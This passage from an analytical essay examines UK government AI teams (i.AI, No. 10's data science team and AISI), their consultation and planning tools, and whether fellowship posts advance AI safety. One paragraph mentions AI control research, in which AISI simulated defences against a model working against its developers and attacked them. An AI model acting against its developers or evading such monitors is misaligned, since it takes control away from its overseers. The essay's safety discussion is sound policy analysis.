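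On replies that came through a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below their score of 0.48 against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. i.AI found this encouraging, but such a large jump is hard to explain by better sorting alone. A fairer test would have reviewers choose themes without seeing Consult's.

Officials mostly need to know which themes are most common, and the results on that are more reassuring. The reviewers' changes moved common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only four of 140 moved more than two places.

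The time saved is clearest in the Water Commission's case. Consult sorted the replies in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The checking averaged less than two seconds per reply, so the experts cannot have read them all. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* says the Commission compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. Its staff also read replies from stakeholders in full.

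The government hopes that Consult will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. This forecast is generous, since it appears to count all the time officials now spend on manual analysis. According to i.AI's *Insights* page, when DSIT used the software behind Consult on 800 replies about digital inclusion, officials found the main themes faster but still had to read every reply to write their report.

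Another Humphrey tool, Redbox, summarised documents and drafted briefings for 5,330 officials at its peak. i.AI stopped developing it once Microsoft and others began to offer similar tools in software that departments already had. The government justified the change partly with a trial in which Microsoft Copilot appeared to save officials two weeks a year. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports more mixed results. Officials reported saving 26 minutes a day in the main trial and 19 at the Department for Work and Pensions, while the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence of a gain. Stopping Redbox was still reasonable, because there was little point in paying engineers to copy a product the government had already bought.

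### Evidence, standards and rules

These tools mostly influence policy by supplying evidence for decisions. The government says that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* confirms that the replies informed its recommendations. Consult sorted those replies faster than people could have, but this does not show that ministers would have decided differently, or much later, without it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* also has an annex on its use of Consult. Engineers who work on the tool affect how well ministers understand what the public told them, but have no say in the decisions ministers then make.

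The teams also help set standards for government's own use of AI. i.AI has published principles for checking that AI tools are safe and reliable, opened an online hub where public bodies share guidance, and released evaluations that include unfavourable results. With the charity Nesta, it asked 144 members of the public about Consult, and most supported it. It is less clear how many departments follow i.AI's example.

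10DS is doing similar work on AI tutors. About 70 teachers posed as their pupils in conversations with leading models, and the team assessed the replies for safety and for qualities such as how much mental effort they demand from a child. Mulgrew said the aim is to give schools benchmarks and guardrails for choosing products, not to build a government tutor. A developer of such products pointed out that this testing could reveal unsafe or unhelpful answers, but not whether a bored child would use the tutor at all. Mulgrew agreed that his team had not done much on that yet.

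There is almost no evidence that these teams have shaped rules for AI companies. The tutoring benchmarks come closest, since companies that want to sell to schools may design their products to meet them, but that influence would come through purchasing, not law. i.AI's published work from July 2024 to June 2026 consists of tools, evaluations and advice for public bodies, and none of it covers how to regulate the companies that make the models. Fellows who went to AISI worked on testing advanced models rather than on rules for those companies.

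### Getting beyond pilots

The main criticism of this work is that it produces pilots that do not spread. Hill, of the think tank Re:State, calls this "pilotitis". The government largely agrees. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviewed a year of work on priority projects, including Extract, and found that expanding pilots was slow and took a lot of staff and money. Teams struggled to show early that a tool was worth having, to buy what they needed and to make data usable. Departments also kept duplicating each other's work.

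Consult may be an example. The Department for Transport has its own tool for the same job, which it assessed in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*. i.AI had also been working since 2024 on Lex, a tool for searching and drafting legislation. Mulgrew did not say whether the engineer who built the statute-book tool used Lex.

Mulgrew accepts much of this criticism. He said that former fellows who stay and start new teams help to spread the method, but too slowly. He described the fellowship as "a hack to get around the system", in which ministers let a small team work under different rules to prove what was possible, and said the rest of government now has to change. He wants 10DS to spend the next year or two on tasks that many services share, such as transcription for the police and the large call centres that handle benefits and tax.

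Hill would go further and put centrally funded technical teams inside departments, with the authority to choose where AI would help most. He argues that the No. 10 fellowship is already proving this model on a small scale. That claim is too strong, since most of the evidence for the fellowship comes from the people who run it. Accenture, which supported Hill's research, has an interest in government buying more AI because its chief technology officer also runs Faculty.

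Extract has spread further than most of the teams' tools because MHCLG had a national platform ready for the data and worked through an existing network of councils that were willing to test the tool. Its spread did not depend on i.AI being exempt from the usual rules. An engineer's work is more likely to last if a department wants the result and has a system ready to use it.

The state of public-sector data can be the single largest barrier to expanding a project, according to *How to build a high-impact AI team inside the state*, a draft International Growth Centre playbook on i.AI that Wani (2026) summarises in *How to build an AI team in government*. The playbook gives two examples: health service data is fragmented, and most of councils' historical data is still manual. It recommends combining a few ambitious projects with smaller ones that win support in the meantime, and choosing processes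 that affect large numbers of people. Wani calls i.AI a success, but he helped write the playbook. So did Liam Wilkinson, who is i.AI's head of AI incubation according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (2026). The playbook is best read as advice from people who know the team well, not as an independent assessment.

The last objection is that the government is coming to depend on a few AI companies. i.AI built Extract with Google's Gemini models (Google DeepMind, 2026), and Google is also a supplier of the planning prototype. It won that contract in a competition where bidders had to build a working prototype for planners to judge. This is a good way to choose a supplier, but it does not make the supplier easier to replace later.

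i.AI's best protection is to own the software around the model. Consult's code is public, and DSIT's *Consult* transparency record describes it as a series of prompts for language models, with no outside supplier. i.AI could switch to another model, though it would have to test the accuracy again. Departments without engineers of their own have fewer choices. Hill found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were missing from the main frameworks through which government buys technology, and that officials were unsure whether they could use the companies' models through existing cloud contracts. If they decide that they can, they will depend on the cloud provider as well as the company that makes the model.

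## Whether these jobs advance AI safety

The Effective Altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, lists the *No10 Innovation Fellowship* on its opportunities board under institutional decision-making and international security, not as an AI safety job. The listed benefits are building skills, learning about important causes and testing one's fit for a career. The description contains no argument that a fellow would make AI safer. A listing like this suggests only that a post is worth considering.

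People do argue in detail for working at AISI. Geoffrey Irving led a safety team at Google DeepMind before joining AISI as a research director. His *Why I joined AISI* urged other technical people to follow, arguing that coordination over AI is important and under-resourced. When he left in 2026, he renewed the case in *Reflections on AISI*, writing that AISI's research "translates unusually directly into policy and action" and that its staff have a lot of access to senior decision-makers. This is partly recruitment, since Irving will stay on as an adviser and invited candidates to contact him, but it is also a reasoned case from someone who did the job. It does not cover i.AI or 10DS.

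### From a government job to lower risk

The argument that a technologist in government makes AI safer has four steps: government is short of technical people, a post puts one of them close to decisions, that person's advice changes some decisions, and those changes make serious harm from AI less likely. Each step has less evidence than the one before.

The shortage is clear for government as a whole, given its unfilled digital posts and i.AI's slow hiring. AISI has grown faster. Its chair announced in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. AISI's *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, over five times i.AI's budget for 2024–25. Even so, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI, whose top salary was £145,000, found recruiting hard.

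Some fellows have had access to government decision-making. In Government Transformation's *Transforming government through innovation*, Mulgrew described a fellow who took 48 hours to build tools that COBRA, the government's emergency committee, used during summer riots. In the No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Testimonials*, the deputy head of No. 10's Business Unit said another fellow advised the unit on AI adoption and joined its technical conversations with company bosses. Neither example concerns the dangers of advanced AI. Fellows get close to the decisions their host team works on, and for most fellows those decisions have little to do with AI safety.

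Irving gives the best example of advice reaching a decision. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. He did not say which words changed as a result, or whether the companies promised anything they would otherwise have refused. He also wrote that much of AISI's influence is behind the scenes, which is plausible, but outsiders have only his word for it.

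The last step is the hardest to support because AISI, as The Star noted, has no regulatory power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AISI has no basis in legislation, and that if a company refuses access to a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. An alarming test result therefore reduces risk only if the company or a minister chooses to act on it.

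Developers continue to work with AISI, which has tested more than 30 advanced models. Irving also described progress in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers. When AISI began this research, no developer had such defences, so its researchers simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors as a defence. That is encouraging, but both companies have their own safety teams, and Irving did not claim that AISI's research led them to do so.

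### The fellows at AISI

The strongest argument that the No. 10 route advances AI safety is that it supplied some of AISI's first staff. Mulgrew said in his talk that 10DS placed "a couple" of fellows there from day one, and that they helped set up its work on cybersecurity. One was Harry Coppock, who according to Mulgrew "led on" Inspect, AISI's software for testing models.

Inspect has three main parts (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). A dataset contains the test questions and the right answers or marking guidance. A solver is code that controls how the model tackles each question, for example in one attempt or with tools such as a web browser. A scorer marks the result. Mulgrew described Inspect as a safe, isolated environment for testing AI agents, but isolation is only one of its features, and testers have to set it up properly.

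Inspect would be an impressive result for the fellowship if Coppock had led its creation. AISI has made the code public, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. The safety organisation METR calls Inspect central to its evaluations, and Apollo Research, which also tests models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial.

However, AISI names J.J. Allaire, a well-known software developer, as the creator of Inspect. Allaire's case study, *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* (2024), also says he leads its development. The code's public history supports this. In a copy from about autumn 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* counts 1,613 proposed changes, 655 of them (about two-fifths) from two accounts in Allaire's name. None of the other most active accounts is recognisably Coppock's. The project's official citation credits the institute and no individuals.

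Coppock has clearly worked on evaluation at AISI. *HiBayES*, on which he is second author, presents a statistical method for estimating a model's abilities when its results vary from one run to the next. The accompanying software analyses the logs that Inspect produces. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also cites a guide to log analysis by a group that includes Coppock and Allaire. Perhaps Coppock led some early work on Inspect, or work that used it, and Mulgrew shortened the story for his audience. Coppock should not get the main credit for Inspect.

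The second claim, that a fellow had a leading part in the first pre-release test of an advanced model, has better support because it comes from AISI as well as from Mulgrew. Ollie Ilott, then AISI's director, wrote in a testimonial for the No10 Innovation Fellowship that a fellow on the cyber team "led our work" on that test. The same fellow later led a project on whether models can write convincing phishing emails aimed at particular people, and added university-level hacking challenges to AISI's tests.

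AISI's records confirm the testing but not the fellow's role. Hogarth announced in February 2024 that pre-release testing had begun, and AISI's *Our fourth progress report* discussed it again that May, but neither the announcement nor the report named a fellow. The joint British and American test described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* took place later that year, so it was not the first. Other people also had senior roles in this work. MATS's biography *Cozmin Ududec (Coz)* describes Ududec as co-lead of AISI's pre-deployment testing team.

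Mulgrew told Government Transformation that the fellow who worked on the first test spent half their time on it and the other half building a health tool that is now going to clinical trial. Ilott was almost certainly describing the same person. Neither named the tester, but it may have been Coppock, since AISI had only a couple of fellows at the start. The fellowship's two best AISI stories may therefore be about one person.

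### Adoption work and safety work

Most of these posts have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. i.AI's purpose is adoption, and in its 2026 advert for an *Onboarding Lead*, the team described its work as "shaping how government adopts AI in practice". The No10 Innovation Fellowship lists AISI among the partners of its first 14 fellows, along with i.AI and the Foreign Office.

Some adoption work does include safety. Imperial College London's *Fellows* page lists an i.AI manager who leads a safety evaluation of AI tutors with the leading AI companies. Methods also pass between the teams, as i.AI keeps its own copy of AISI's *HiBayES* software. The government once planned closer cooperation. When AISI released Inspect, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) said that AISI, i.AI and No. 10 would bring people together to build open-source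 safety tools. An engineer at i.AI could learn skills that AISI needs, but making a tutor safe for children is a different problem from finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Adoption could even work against safety by making strict rules harder to introduce. Once councils and benefit offices depend on a company's models, a rule that delays or withdraws a model also disrupts public services. Ministers who have promised savings from AI would have more to lose from such a rule. But officials who see AI tools fail may learn where rules are needed, and the government, as a large customer, can refuse to buy unsafe products.

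Recent British policy doesn't show which effect is stronger. In February 2025 the UK declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI and changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the new name removed civil society's concerns from AISI's scope. Both decisions came more than a year before Extract opened to every planning authority, so dependence on such tools can't explain them, though hopes of future savings might. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes dealing with security risks as necessary to "build public trust and ensure safe adoption". That is a good defence of safety work while ministers believe the work helps adoption, but a weaker one when a test result is a reason to slow down.

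### Short terms and replacements

A fellowship of six to 12 months leaves little time to learn how a department works, build something and see whether anyone acts on it. Ilott credited one AISI fellow with three substantial pieces of testing, which suggests that a skilled person can still achieve a lot. Some fellows stay much longer. Coppock was still publishing with AISI in 2025, and another former fellow, Dan James, founded Justice AI. Mulgrew told Government Transformation that most fellows stay, but gave no figures.

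It also matters who would have done the job otherwise. With fewer than one in 100 applicants succeeding, No. 10 may have turned down someone almost as good. A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

Added value = a − p × b

The successful applicant adds *a* − *p* × *b*, where *a* is what they achieve, *b* is what the runner-up would have achieved, and *p* is the chance that No. 10 would have hired the runner-up. Suppose *a* is 1 and the runner-up would have done 90% as well. If *p* is 90%, the successful applicant adds 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or about a fifth of what they appear to achieve. If *p* is 50%, they add 0.55. These numbers are illustrative, and a full comparison would include what both people would have done in other jobs.

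How much an extra good applicant adds depends on whether a team has too few places or too few good applicants. If No. 10 has a fixed number of places and several candidates meet its standard, each person it hires displaces another. If it hires everyone who meets the standard, an extra good applicant means an extra fellow. The success rate could be low in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies. i.AI had unfilled posts in 2025, but an extra applicant would not have helped much if slow hiring was the cause.

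### Applying to AISI directly

For someone whose aim is safety, a job at AISI is usually the better choice. Its staff test advanced models every day, while a No. 10 fellow does so only if placed at AISI. AISI's 2026 advert for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* also promised "direct lines to No. 10", so the fellowship is not the only way to get that access. A fellow may be able to negotiate considerably more pay, since No. 10 offered up to £200,000 in 2025, but AISI's top salary matches i.AI's.

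Inspect strengthens the case for applying directly. Husain reports that Allaire developed the tool during a sabbatical at AISI, and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since adopted it. The fellowship is meant to produce this sort of result, where an outsider on a temporary stay builds something much of the field uses, but Allaire did not go through the fellowship.

Irving's experience is relevant to people choosing between AISI and an AI company. He joined AISI thinking he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed most of the useful research needed a company's computing power and access to its models. He now calls that belief "a bad take". Some work does need that access, but he thinks companies pursue a fairly narrow range of approaches and that independent researchers may find the approaches that work.

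People who want to influence the rules for AI companies may do better in a policy team. Rebecca Anselmetti worked on AI safety legislation and the Seoul commitments at DSIT before moving to AISI, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Rebecca Anselmetti* page. Her work at DSIT was closer to those rules than any published work by i.AI's engineers.

The fellowship makes more sense for a good engineer with no background in safety research, who might not get a job at AISI. Before accepting, they should ask whether No. 10 will agree to an AISI placement. Without one, the fellowship's contribution to AI safety depends on what they do afterwards.

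### Where people go next

According to the Incubator for AI's *About us* page, former staff now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as in the health service and the Ministry of Justice. The page gives no numbers or job titles. An alumnus at Anthropic could be testing models for dangerous abilities or selling them to governments, and those jobs would affect safety very differently.

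On a hopeful reading, these moves spread knowledge. Someone who has built tools for councils can show an AI company where its models fail in public services. People who leave AISI and the policy teams often keep working on AI risk. Peter Wallich, formerly AISI's senior AI risk manager, now mentors safety researchers at a non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Just Security's *Theo Bearman* page describes his move from AI regulation at DSIT to security research at the think tank IAPS. Irving is leaving AISI to start a non-profit that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

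People also bring knowledge from AI companies into government. Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who was AISI's chief technology officer in May 2026, came from OpenAI. AISI could hardly test the companies' models well without people who know how the companies work.

Less hopefully, the companies may gain influence by hiring former officials. A former official knows whom to call in Whitehall and what departments want to buy. An official who hopes to join a company may also be reluctant to criticise it. This matters most at AISI, whose staff test the products of possible future employers. At i.AI, the risk is mainly in the choice of models and suppliers, since its engineers do not write rules for the companies.

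Influence need not involve favours. Irving wrote that he arrived at AISI with his "AI lab blinders on", having adopted the companies' view of which safety research mattered. He changed his mind after working outside them. An engineer who moves from i.AI to an AI company may come to share the company's view and then, in good faith, pass it on when advising former colleagues.

Laura Gilbert's career fits both readings. She was i.AI's founding director, and after leaving government in January 2025 she became head of the AI for Government programme at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, according to LSE's *Dr Laura Gilbert* page. She runs AI for Government programmes jointly for the institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), and is also an expert adviser on AI to DSIT, according to EIT's *Dr Laura Gilbert* page. Other governments can now learn from someone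 who built two technical teams at the centre of British government. But EIT's founder, Larry Ellison, also co-founded Oracle, which sells software and cloud services to governments. An adviser in Gilbert's position could affect how much government spends on such products, even if she never recommends Oracle.
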